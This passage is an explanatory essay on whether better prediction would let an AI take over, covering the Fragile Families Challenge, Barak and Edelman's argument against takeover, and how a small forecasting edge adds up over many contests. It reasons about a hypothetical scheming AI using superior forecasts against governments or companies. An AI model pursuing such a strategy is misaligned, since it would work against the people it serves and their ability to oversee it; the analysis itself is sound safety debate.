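All of these experiments concern averages over many people, while the plan in Friedman's story depends on one cook. In the Fragile Families Challenge, Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) tested how well anyone could predict what happens to particular people. They gave 160 research teams data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth, with nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family up to the child's ninth year. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers withheld some of the outcomes so they could score the predictions.

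The best models explained only about 20% of the variation between families in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model using four predictors chosen by a researcher who knew the field did almost as well.

The challenge shows that having a lot of information about someone doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction of what will happen to them. It is less clear how far this result applies to a capable AI. A few thousand families is a small sample for learning how 13,000 facts interact, and the surveys took place years apart. An AI that read a person's messages every day would have different information, and it would usually be predicting a choice next week rather than an outcome six years away. But an eviction can still result from something that a file on the family doesn't contain, such as a landlord's decision or a car accident.

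### Whether intelligence pays off over the long term

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman use the limits of prediction to argue against a common account of AI takeover. They distinguish AI that pursues its own long-term goals from AI that performs short tasks for people. They accept that machines will far surpass us at many short tasks, such as writing code or evaluating a position in a game. But they argue that chance and incomplete information matter more over longer periods, so each extra unit of intelligence improves the result less. People could also give the short tasks to AI tools and make the long-term decisions themselves. An AI with its own long-term strategy would then have little advantage over people who use such tools.

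Their evidence includes Swedish data on the cognitive tests young men took when called up for military service. Politicians and company heads had scored above average, but usually below doctors. Other researchers who used the same tests found that the median head of a large Swedish company was in the top 17% of the population. Somebody can therefore lead thousands of people for years without being exceptionally clever, as one would expect if other things matter more for long-term success.

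The scores have other explanations. Medical schools select students by their grades, while voters and company boards also look for ambition, charm and connections. Many of the cleverest people may not want to run for office. Leaders can also hire clever advisers, whose scores don't appear in the data. Even a perfect comparison of mayors with doctors would cover only the narrow range of human ability, so we could learn little from it about a machine well outside that range.

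A benefit that falls with time can still matter over many attempts. Suppose better forecasts give one side a 52% chance of winning each of many equal and independent contests. That edge hardly matters in a single contest, but over 1,000 contests that side wins the majority about nine times in ten. An AI could use such an edge over many attempts, as a casino does, but could not rely on it to bring down a particular government with a single small intervention, such as a phone call.

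Barak and Edelman's point about tools is harder to answer, because AI forecasters are already for sale. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. While that remains true, a potential target, such as a government or company, can buy forecasts almost as good as the schemer's. The schemer's advantage would grow if an AI developer kept a much stronger forecaster to itself, or if people with access to good forecasts ignored them.
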